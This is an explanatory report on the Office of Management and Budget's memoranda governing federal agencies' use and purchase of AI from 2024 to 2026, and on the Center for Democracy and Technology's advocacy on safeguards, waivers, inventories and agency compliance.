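# Samir Jain and the Center for Democracy and Technology on OMB's Rules for Federal Use of AI

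## What are the OMB rules, and who speaks for CDT on them?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the federal government. Since 2024 it has set the rules for how federal agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. It issues them as memoranda, which executive agencies must follow even though Congress doesn't vote on them. The rules cover AI systems that agencies build or buy, but not private companies' own uses of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, has tried to shape the rules since OMB published its first draft in November 2023. Samir Jain is CDT's vice president of policy.

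### Where OMB's authority comes from

In practice, OMB has three arms, which handle the budget, management and the review of legislation. Friedler and Selbst (2025) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the management arm regularly issues memoranda on how agencies adopt and buy technology, and that the AI rules are among them. Their article is partly an insider's account, because Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to the first AI memorandum while she worked in the Biden White House.

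OMB bases its rules on statutes as well as the president's authority. When one commenter on the 2023 draft doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using AI that broke the rules, OMB set out its legal grounds in a published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The oldest ground is a general power to set binding government-wide policy on information technology. Congress later added two statutes specific to AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to send the head of each agency a memorandum on the use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeats that instruction, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, and lets OMB's director address any other issue relevant to appropriate use or to protecting privacy and government data.

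That last provision is broad, and OMB relies on it. Neither act lists the safeguards an agency must apply. The explicit order to write minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A new administration can change a great deal without Congress. The president can revoke an executive order, and OMB can replace its own memorandum. Both statutes require OMB to update its guidance periodically. But OMB cannot repeal the statutes, which require it to issue guidance of some kind and require agencies to publish their plans for complying with that guidance and to prepare the inventories. The inventories have a bipartisan history. President Trump first ordered them in 2020, in Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote them into law two years later.

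The next OMB director could change the safeguards themselves unless Congress passed another statute to protect them. In June 2024, Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis proposed such a statute for government purchasing, the PREPARED for AI Act. Washington Technology's *Senators look to mitigate risks in AI procurement* (2024) traced Peters's interest in codifying such guidance to a hearing the previous September. CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, endorsed the bill in a statement that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published, praising it for "codifying transparency, risk evaluation, and other safeguards."

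An agency that ignores the rules is disobeying a lawful instruction, but OMB largely decides the consequences. Several commenters on the 2023 draft wanted OMB to make an agency's budget depend on its compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and would not commit in advance to a penalty that no statute or executive order specified.

### From the 2023 draft to M-26-04

OMB published its draft on November 1, 2023, and received 208 written comments before the comment period closed on December 5. The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, came out on March 28, 2024. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply its safeguards to the AI uses that needed them, or stop those uses until they complied. A companion memorandum on procurement, M-24-18, is dated September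 24, 2024. OMB released it the following week, according to *OMB Finalizes Guidance on Federal Government AI Procurement* (2024), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group.

The change of president did not cancel either memorandum at once. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not address what agencies had already done under it. The process of replacing the memoranda began on January 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which started a review of the inherited policies. On April 3, OMB issued M-25-21 on the use of AI and M-25-22 on its procurement, which the White House (2025) announced as revisions required by the January order. M-25-21 expressly rescinds and replaces M-24-10, and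 is addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulatory agencies.

A later, narrower memorandum, M-26-04, concerns the large language models that agencies buy, the kind of system behind chatbots. OMB issued it on December 11, 2025, according to Lawfare. An earlier executive order had called for guidance to make such models comply with a set of "Unbiased AI Principles," and M-26-04 provides it. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

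### The vocabulary of the memoranda

Both administrations took their broad definition of AI from a 2019 defense statute. It covers generative AI, and because OMB added that no system is too simple to count, it also covers statistical methods that few people would now call AI. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which sorts patients by risk using a set of logistic regressions, a standard technique for estimating probabilities. A rule that covered only chatbots and neural networks would not cover that system.

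Most AI that falls under the definition faces few demands. The heavier obligations depend on what a system does to people. M-24-10 had two categories for this:

- **Rights-impacting AI** has a significant effect on a person's civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to resources and services. Software that determines whether a student is eligible for financial aid is an everyday case.
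- **Safety-impacting AI** has a significant effect on human life, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Software that helps run an emergency service fits here, since an error in dispatching an ambulance can cost a life.

M-25-21 merges the two into a single category, **high-impact AI**. Friedler and Selbst judge that the category covers largely the same systems as before, although the lists of examples differ. Each memorandum lists uses that an agency must presume are covered, so that staff do not have to apply the general definition every time. Student aid was on the 2024 list but is not on the 2025 one, so an agency with a student-aid system must now decide for itself whether the general definition, which still mentions access to education, applies.

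Suppose that in 2024 an education agency wanted to use AI to decide aid applications. Its **Chief AI Officer**, the official responsible for AI governance, would oversee how the agency applied the rules. (The larger agencies also need an AI governance board.) Because this use affects rights, the agency would have to meet the **minimum practices**, the safeguards without which it may not use the system. One of these is an **AI impact assessment**, a written record of the system's purpose, expected benefit, data and risks. Others are testing the system before use, monitoring it afterwards, and training the staff who operate it. Testing before use is strictly required, but the agency would have to take account of public feedback only "where appropriate."

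If the agency could not meet one of the practices, it would have to stop using the AI unless its Chief AI Officer granted a **waiver**, a written decision to excuse that use from one or more of the practices. Either way, the system would normally appear in the agency's **AI use case inventory**, the annual list of current and planned AI uses that it must compile and, with exceptions, publish. The inventory is the main way for people outside government to learn that the system exists.

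### What falls outside the rules

The largest exclusion is for national security. M-24-10 did not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, as defined in federal law. Executive Order 14110 had already made the same exclusion and assigned those systems to a separate national security memorandum. The Advancing American AI Act exempts the intelligence agencies from all its requirements and the Department of Defense from its inventory requirement.

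Commenters on the draft worried that an agency could give the national security label to a system with only a slight security purpose, and so use this exclusion to shield AI used for policing or immigration. Others asked about systems that serve both national security and other purposes. OMB answered that federal law limits which systems can carry the label, that agencies should not apply it lightly, and that labeled systems face strict cybersecurity controls. This addresses only part of the concern, because cybersecurity controls protect a system from intruders but do little for a person the system has wrongly flagged.

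The rules also don't cover AI systems that an agency uses solely for research, or a regulator's assessment of an AI product when it is preparing to enforce the law against the product's maker. CDT's *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023) pointed out that the draft did not extend to grants, although local housing authorities had used federal grants to buy surveillance cameras, which they then used to monitor and discipline tenants.

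The memoranda do not override other law. If the Constitution or a statute entitles someone to notice of a decision, the agency must still give it, even when its Chief AI Officer has waived a similar requirement under OMB's rules.

### CDT and Samir Jain

CDT is about thirty years old and describes itself as nonpartisan. Its president told a House committee that it works to protect civil rights, civil liberties and democratic values in the digital age (Givens, 2026, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*). Jain leads its policy advocacy, and his job includes setting CDT's policy agenda and overseeing how its teams carry it out. Under President Obama, he was an associate deputy attorney general in the Justice Department and the National Security Council's senior director for cybersecurity policy at the White House, according to his biography at AcademyHealth, a health research organization.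 American University Washington College of Law's *Samir Jain* lists the same posts. It calls him CDT's Director of Policy, but he used the title of vice president when he testified to Congress in April 2024.

No known statement by Jain addresses the OMB memoranda, so this report draws CDT's positions on them from its filings and from colleagues who spoke by name. The closest statement is his April testimony, given three weeks after OMB issued M-24-10. In *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*, Jain (2024) urged a House subcommittee to pass a general privacy law, which he called "a necessary foundation for addressing artificial intelligence." He did not mention OMB, but he objected that the draft bill exempted companies that handle data on behalf of government bodies. He wanted those companies to follow the government body's directions, collect no more data than the service needs, and return the data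 when the work ends. These views concern contractors' duties under a privacy statute, and it would be a stretch to treat them as his judgment of OMB's procurement rules.

CDT made its main filings on the memoranda as an organization. Its December 2023 comments, addressed to OMB's director at the time, Shalanda Young, carry no individual's signature. In January 2024 CDT joined eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, in a shorter list of requests, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024). Because the list reflects what nine organizations could agree on, it is weaker evidence of CDT's own priorities than the comments CDT filed alone. On April 29, CDT (2024) sent OMB a separate filing on procurement that drew heavily on a report CDT had just published.

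In a November email to supporters, CDT (2024) credited its Equity in Civic Technology team with the advocacy on both government use and procurement. Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, gave the organization's public reaction to the April 2025 memoranda. In a statement carried in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), Anex-Ries welcomed the safeguards that the new text kept and reserved judgment on whether agencies would apply them.

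## What did CDT ask of the 2024 memo, and what did it get?

CDT liked most of OMB's draft and wanted it to go further. In its comments of December 5, 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) praised OMB for requiring impact assessments, human review and public notice. It traced those requirements to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House science office had published the year before. Friedler and Selbst trace the Blueprint to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. CDT therefore had much of what it wanted before it commented, and it devoted most of its 24 pages to gaps in the draft.

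CDT applauded the final memorandum, M-24-10, when it came out in March 2024. According to an article on Nordot, CDT thought the policy would let the federal government lead by example and would show the public how agencies use AI. But OMB met only some of CDT's specific requests. It required agencies to publish more about their waivers, accepted a weakened version of one request about impact assessments, and added a few uses to the list of those covered. It rejected or did not take up most requests that would have limited agency officials' discretion.

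Where OMB did agree with CDT, CDT's influence is hard to establish, because OMB's reply to the comments does not name the commenters and other groups often wanted the same things. For example, the joint list that CDT and its allies drew up in January 2024 shows that eight of the nine groups had asked for tighter rules on waivers.

### The minimum practices in the final text

The practices follow the life of a system. Suppose again that an education agency wanted software to decide applications for student aid. OMB required the agency to first complete an impact assessment, which had to document, among other things, which people the system would affect most and where its data came from. The agency then had to test the software in conditions as close as possible to real use. If the vendor would not share its code or data, the agency could send the system queries and study the outputs. Finally,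 someone who had not worked directly on developing the system had to review the assessment and the test results. OMB called this an independent evaluation, but the reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer.

Six more duties applied while the system was running. The agency had to:

- monitor the system for declining performance and for changes in its effect on people;
- have people review the risks at least once a year, and repeat the real-world test;
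- reduce any new risks, or stop using the system if it could not bring them down to an acceptable level;
- train the staff who operate it, including against the habit of trusting a machine too readily;
- decide which actions the AI must not take without additional human oversight;
- tell the public about the system in plain language.

Because student aid affects rights, the agency would have had six further duties. Before using the system, it had to check for discrimination and consult the affected communities. During use, it had to keep monitoring for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions, let them appeal to a human, and let them opt out of the AI. The appeal and opt-out duties applied only "where practicable," and agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

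Most of this was already in the draft, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the final version stayed close to it. Some small wording changes still mattered. OMB's draft required agencies to notify people, where practicable, whenever AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them. The final version dropped "where practicable" but limited the duty to adverse decisions. People applying for aid, for example, would still get a general notice that the service used AI, but the agency had to individually tell only those it refused that AI had played a part in the decision.

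OMB also moved the compliance deadline from August 1, 2024, to December 1, after many commenters called the draft's date too aggressive. An agency that still could not comply could ask OMB, before October 15, for one extension of up to a year. FedScoop reported that the 2025 memorandum gave agencies another year to document their compliance.

### Impact assessments and tests for bias

Under the draft, agencies that could not quantify a system's benefit had to show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. CDT wanted every assessment to record the expected benefit relative to options without AI. It argued that writing down the alternatives would make officials think about how AI in particular can fail. The comparison would also give affected people something to judge the system against, and the agency might find that it could do the job better without AI. CDT thought the change might be simple,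 since a federal questionnaire already included a question about what other approaches an agency had considered.

OMB partly adopted this. In the final text, the analysis should show that AI is "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies." The consumer group Public Citizen, in *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights*, welcomed this as a requirement to explain why an agency chose AI over other solutions. But the sentence applies only where an agency cannot quantify the benefit, so an agency with a figure for shorter waiting times would not strictly have to compare the system with anything. In its reply to commenters, OMB said the draft already directed agencies to decide on the evidence whether AI suited a task, and it did not present the new wording as a concession.

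CDT also wanted agencies to publish their assessments of rights- and safety-impacting systems, with a permanent link from each inventory entry. The published assessments would include the size of each training dataset, the demographic groups for which the agency had measured effects, and the results for each group. CDT would accept a shorter version if it covered matters such as known causes of failure and the vendor's terms of service. OMB did not include a publication requirement. It replied to similar requests that existing laws and policies already restrict the release of some information, including classified material, personal information and records of internal deliberation. Those limits are real, but they are a better reason to withhold parts of an assessment than to require no publication at all.

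OMB also did not adopt the common standard CDT proposed for these assessments. CDT had suggested that OMB develop one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already sorts federal information systems by whether a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage. A standard for AI could likewise set stricter requirements for riskier systems. Instead, OMB itself specified the contents of an assessment, encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's voluntary risk framework, and left shared templates to a council of agencies. The council resembles the cross-agency working group CDT had asked for, although President Biden had already ordered its creation.

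On discrimination, CDT's most technical proposal was that OMB consider requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm." Developers usually build several candidate models before choosing one. Two candidates can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, so a developer who looks may find one that treats groups more equally without losing accuracy. CDT cited research by Emily Black and colleagues concluding that such an alternative "almost always exists," and argued that the search costs little because developers compare models anyway.

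OMB did not require agencies to search for a fairer model. Under the final text, agencies must test for significant disparities between groups and mitigate those that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If they cannot adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, they must stop using the AI for decisions. An agency could meet these duties by adjusting the model it had already chosen.

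To test for such disparities, an agency has to know or estimate who belongs to which group. CDT cited a review of the plans agencies wrote under President Biden's racial equity orders, which found that 21 of 25 agencies described their lack of demographic data as a barrier to carrying out the plans. That figure concerns equity work in general, so it doesn't show how many AI systems an agency would be unable to test. CDT argued that agencies also had a motive not to look for bias, quoting testimony gathered by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that employees "prefer to remain unaware" of it because they fear lawsuits.

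CDT wanted OMB to make demographic data easier to collect and to restrict its use to measuring and correcting bias. It relayed Stanford researchers' proposals to interpret the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Privacy Act in ways that would speed up surveys and permit bias assessments. CDT also wrote that missing data should never be "a free pass," and asked OMB to advise agencies on estimating race from surnames and addresses. This method can give the wrong size for a disparity but is useful for showing its direction.

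OMB said the proposed changes under the two statutes were beyond the scope of the memorandum. Other commenters had opposed collecting more demographic data, and OMB said it had focused the final text on data agencies have "ready access" to. Agencies must still test for disparities between groups, but OMB did not explain how they should do so without knowing who belongs to each group.

### Waivers

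The draft let a Chief AI Officer waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The first ground covers safeguards that do harm, for example by delaying an emergency system. The second concerns the agency's own work, and an official under pressure could read it broadly. A waiver would last as long as the agency used the AI, unless the officer revoked it, and the officer had to reconsider it only if conditions changed significantly.

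CDT argued that, without further checks, the waiver provision gave agencies an incentive to skip the rules, and it offered two models from administrative law. Agencies normally have to invite public comment before they issue a regulation, but may skip that step for "good cause." Courts have refused to accept a bare claim of emergency, an agency's efficiency goals, or the need to meet a statutory deadline as good cause. CDT wanted similar limits on waivers, so that an agency could not justify one by citing a delay it had caused.

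CDT's other model was the test that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies when a telephone company asks it not to enforce a rule. The company must show that the rule is unnecessary for keeping its charges and practices fair, that consumers do not need the rule for protection, and that not enforcing it would serve the public interest. The company must meet all three conditions, whereas an agency seeking a waiver under OMB's draft had to meet only one of two.

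CDT also asked OMB to set a strong presumption against waivers, limit group waivers to extraordinary circumstances, require published reasons for waivers, and report yearly on whether agencies were granting them appropriately. The filing is inconsistent about who grants waivers. CDT first asks OMB to clarify "its process for granting waivers," but later correctly notes that each agency's Chief AI Officer would grant them.

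Both of CDT's models rely on an outside body to decide whether the standard has been met. Courts review claims of good cause, and the FCC rules on the companies' requests. But M-24-10 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a badly reasoned waiver could not rely on the memorandum in court. A stricter standard would have had little effect unless OMB enforced it.

OMB kept both grounds for waivers word for word and added no presumption against them. It still allowed group waivers for closely related systems with substantially identical risks. Most of its additions concerned disclosure. A Chief AI Officer had to base each waiver on a written assessment of the particular system and its context, and could not delegate the decision. As in the draft, the officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and supporting evidence. Every year the agency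 had to certify that its waivers were still valid and publish a summary of each one with its justification, as far as law and policy allowed. That largely met CDT's request for published reasons, although the summaries did not have to appear in the inventory. The agency that granted a waiver also did the yearly check, and OMB did not promise the annual report CDT wanted.

The final text added a looser ground for waiving one safeguard, the right to opt out. A Chief AI Officer could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair, or if offering one would impose "undue hardship on the agency." The hardship ground is close to the kind of excuse CDT wanted OMB to reject.

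On the day OMB issued the memorandum, the Brennan Center (2024) objected that waivers were "not subject to external review." Faiza Patel, who directs its liberty and national security program, wanted agencies to be exempt only in truly exceptional circumstances, with OMB reviewing and challenging their decisions. The memorandum's text largely supports the objection, because OMB received the evidence for each waiver but did not have to assess it, approve the waiver or respond. But an agency that wanted more time to comply needed OMB's permission, so it was procedurally easier to waive a safeguard indefinitely than to postpone it for a year.

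Still, OMB could have used what it received, for example in the periodic accountability reviews the memorandum mentions. Outsiders could also criticize a published justification, which they could not have done if the waiver had stayed secret. But the memorandum did not require anyone outside the agency to do either.

CDT's reaction was milder. In IAPP's *US OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*, CDT policy counsel Ridhi Shetty welcomed the requirement to consult the public but said it was unclear what checks would apply to waivers and undisclosed uses. She described the policies as a minimum that agencies should build on.

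### Inventories

CDT had good evidence that the inventory requirement was not working. Stanford researchers had reviewed 220 agencies and found that three out of four of those that might have had to publish an inventory had not. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, but the researchers also found that nearly half of the 49 agencies with publicly known AI uses had published no inventory.

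The inventories that did exist were often uninformative. CDT's review in the summer of 2023 found single-line entries, many of them undated. One entry from the National Institutes of Health described protecting computers from cyberthreats without explaining what the AI did. An Agriculture Department entry listed statistical techniques without giving their purpose. The inventories were poor partly because staff did not agree on what counted as AI. NASA's inspector general found that employees had reported AI according to their "own individual understanding" of the term, which left the agency without a reliable way to track it.

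CDT therefore wanted OMB to require that each entry explain:

- what data goes into the system, and what it predicts or decides;
- the agency's goal, and how it will measure success;
- when in a process the agency uses the system, and for how long it plans to keep it;
- which offices will use it.

Each entry would also have to state whether the use affected rights or safety, and why. CDT asked for dated entries in plain language, one central inventory with an archive of past versions, and a public list of agencies that had failed to submit their inventories.

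OMB adopted some of this. From 2024, agencies had to identify their rights- and safety-impacting uses and report the risks and how they were managing them, as the draft had already proposed. OMB left the remaining fields to later instructions. The memorandum required each agency to post its inventory on its own website but did not order a central one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (March 2025), a group of organizations urged the new administration to keep the inventories at their existing level of detail.

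For secret and sensitive uses, CDT proposed a classified annex that congressional intelligence committees, GAO and the National Security Council could read. OMB instead expanded a reporting requirement. The draft had required only the Defense Department to give OMB totals for the uses it did not list individually. The final version extended this duty to other agencies with unlisted uses and told them to release the totals, including how many of those uses affected rights or safety. The public would learn more from these totals than from an annex it could not read, but overseers would learn less about any particular system. Intelligence agencies remained exempt from the reporting, which was the omission that most concerned CDT.

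### Which uses the safeguards would reach

CDT asked OMB to make Chief AI Officers responsible for the risks of AI that agencies pay for through grants. OMB refused to apply the rules to grants, saying that the statutes and the executive order concerned agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for awards. OMB's reasoning is a better answer to commenters who wanted to bind state and local governments than to CDT, whose proposal concerned the work of federal officials. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also objected that the memorandum offered no protection from state agencies' misuse of AI, even when those agencies receive federal money.

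The decision on grants limited what CDT gained on public housing. The draft's list of presumed rights-impacting uses covered "tenant screening or controls." CDT asked OMB to add tenant surveillance, and the final list includes monitoring tenants in public housing. But CDT had been worried about local housing authorities' grant-funded cameras, which the new entry would not have covered because M-24-10 applied to federal agencies.

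CDT feared that the list's entries for law enforcement and immigration decisions would both miss some of the work of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which also investigates civil violations. It cited a report that ICE had used facial recognition on the driver's license photographs of one in three American adults. OMB partly met this concern by adding one entry for picking out individuals from a larger group by their faces or other biometrics in publicly accessible spaces, whatever the agency's purpose, and another for forecasting individuals' migration. CDT had also supported adding the use of credit bureau data to the list, but OMB did not do so.

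OMB did not adopt two other requests. CDT wanted the list to cover AI that agencies use to target union membership or workplace organizing, but the final entry mentions workplace surveillance only in general terms. CDT also wanted the safeguards to apply to research on human subjects. The draft exempted research and development from the minimum practices. The final version covered research intended to develop a particular AI application for the agency, but excluded other basic and applied research from the entire memorandum, with no exception for studies involving people.

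OMB also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI. The draft covered a system if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, but the final text required the output to be "a principal basis." An agency could argue that a risk score did not qualify because an official also read the rest of the file. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) called for a broader test. The Brennan Center's Amos Toh told Federal News Network that waivers were one loophole and that a Chief AI Officer's power to decide whether a system met this definition was another.

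The lists of presumed uses limited that power. To remove a listed system from the safeguards, a Chief AI Officer had to document a risk assessment, report the decision to OMB and, where the law allowed, publish a summary. Agencies applied the definition to unlisted systems without those steps. CDT's comments did not address the word "principal" because OMB added it after the comment period closed.

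## What did the 2025 memo change, and have its safeguards held?

M-25-21 kept the main structure of M-24-10 but dropped three safeguards for people affected by AI: testing for disparities between groups, notice of adverse decisions, and the option to opt out. Compliance since then has been uneven. Several large departments had published no evidence of compliance when the deadline passed in April 2026. Agencies have also exempted far more systems by classifying them as not high-impact than by granting waivers.

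### What the new text kept and dropped

The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks." Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the new memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions," according to IAPP. OMB's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said the memoranda addressed a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

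Merging the two old categories simplified an agency's first decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, the CDT analyst, told IAPP that making one determination would probably be "significantly easier." Agencies must still train the people who operate high-impact AI and provide human oversight. The other main practices changed as follows:

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
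| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring | Yes, with a human review and a new real-world test at least once a year | Yes, with periodic testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Test for disparities between demographic groups | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No separate test |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
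| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, "where practicable" | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out | For rights-impacting AI, "where practicable" | No, except in pilots "when possible" |
| Public input | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | A way to submit feedback, "where appropriate" |

The rules still address discrimination. An impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and any plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination, and agencies must monitor for effects that may violate civil rights laws. But no practice requires agencies to compare a system's error rates across groups, which is the usual way to discover a disparity. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* found, from a document dated June 2025, that OMB also stopped asking about such disparities,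 as well as notice and opt-outs, in the inventories.

The loss of notice weakens the right to appeal. Under M-24-10, a student refused financial aid would have learned that AI played a part in the decision. Under M-25-21, the student may be able to ask for a human review, but may never learn that there was an AI output to contest unless another law requires notice.

On one point, M-25-21 is closer to what CDT requested in 2023, because it calls for a comparison with "existing agency processes" in every impact assessment, not only where an agency cannot quantify the benefit.

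Vought also let agencies skip the minimum practices for a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. In 2024 OMB had encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but it exempted only controlled tests and the evaluation of products an agency was considering buying.

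### Waivers, labels and the deadline

M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, though Brookings described public disclosure of waivers as new in the 2025 memo. Vought kept that requirement, the two grounds for a waiver, and the rule that a Chief AI Officer must personally decide on waivers.

M-25-21 is dated April 3, 2025, and gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices or safely stop using the AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) confirms that the deadline was April 3, 2026. Summaries of waivers were due the same day. But Brookings also dated the memoranda April 15, 2025, and put the compliance deadline exactly a year later.

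A less noticed change made it easier to exempt a system on the list of presumed uses from the safeguards. The 2024 memo required a risk assessment and a decision by the Chief AI Officer, who had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can exempt a system by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. Under the new memo's text, OMB will receive these determinations on request, although a table at the end still lists a direct report to OMB. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

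The presumption is also narrower. In 2024 it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, while in 2025 it covers only AI that serves as "a principal basis" for one. Both memoranda used "principal basis" in their definitions, so an agency could have concluded in 2024 that AI with a lesser role was not covered. But it would have had to overcome a presumption that the AI was covered and get its most senior AI official to sign. An agency that finds a safeguard inconvenient can now avoid it more easily by deciding that its AI is not high-impact than by obtaining a waiver.

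The list is shorter. Brookings noted that it omits elections and the copying of a person's likeness. It also omits two uses added in 2024 that had partly addressed CDT's comments: monitoring tenants in public housing and forecasting individuals' migration. It still includes identifying individuals in public spaces by their faces or other biometrics.

### Continuity or reversal?

According to IAPP, Anex-Ries saw the similarities as a sign of growing consensus about how agencies should handle AI, and said agencies should refine their existing work instead of throwing it out. Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change." Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, disagreed. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (2025), she saw a "U-turn on AI risk and harms" and wrote that the testing requirements were gone, along with any mention of equity or bias.

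Goodman was mainly reviewing the procurement memorandum, M-25-22, and the claim about testing does not hold for M-25-21, which requires testing before use. The text supports the continuity reading on impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight, waivers and inventories, but it supports Goodman on discrimination. Brookings did not discuss the loss of the disparity test, notices or opt-outs, which are large omissions for people subject to government decisions.

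Anex-Ries was more guarded than the word "consensus" suggests. He told IAPP that there was "clear tension" between the memoranda and reports of how the new administration was using AI. According to one report, the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had used AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs.

On March 6, four weeks before M-25-21 came out, the ACLU (2025) published a letter to Vought in which 13 organizations asked OMB to preserve the inventories and the minimum practices. They argued that both had roots in President Trump's first term, and pointed out that Congress had told OMB to identify best practices for assessing and mitigating discriminatory impact.

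The 2025 memo, M-25-21, kept the inventories, the testing and the independent review, but dropped the notices and opt-outs. It also dropped an instruction, quoted in the letter, that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. Instead, it has a weaker requirement that agencies stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

CDT did not sign this letter, so the letter is not evidence of what CDT itself requested. But not signing does not mean CDT disagreed, since Anex-Ries publicly defended many of the same safeguards.

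### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It includes pilots, systems still in development, and retired systems (about 9% of the total), so fewer of the reported systems were in regular use.

The Biden administration first published a list of about 1,700 AI uses for 2024, but late submissions and updates raised it to 2,133. The 2025 total is nearly 70% higher than the revised 2024 figure and more than double the original one.

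Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun including research and development uses it had not reported before. Without NASA, the increase is about 50%.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for rights- and safety-impacting uses in 2024. The number still rose, from around 340 to around 430, because the inventory grew so much. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not." Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow."

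Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the first memorandum, told FedScoop that the phrase made little technical sense because high-impact AI usually informs a human. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her criticism also applies to M-24-10. Agencies also downgraded systems under the old rules. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first classified 33% of its 2024 AI uses as rights- or safety-impacting but ended up classifying 20% that way.

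### The April 2026 deadline

When the deadline arrived, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports responses ranging from full compliance to no reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the risk-management entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

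Other claims of compliance looked weaker when compared with the inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory entry showed that monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

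Around the deadline, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. These decisions may well have been right, because a general office assistant is an odd thing to call high-impact. But they also exempted the systems from the practices that had just come due, and outsiders had little information for judging the agencies' reasons.

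Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop described excused an Energy Department search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Anex-Ries said waivers could become more common and were worth watching. He was more critical of the delays, saying that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024 and that it was "pretty concerning" if some still struggled to report progress.

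On April 22, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) announced a one-year retrospective by Anex-Ries on how agencies had carried out the updated guidance. CDT said that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures. It summed up the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice." The claim about gaps holds at least for the agencies that had published no inventory.

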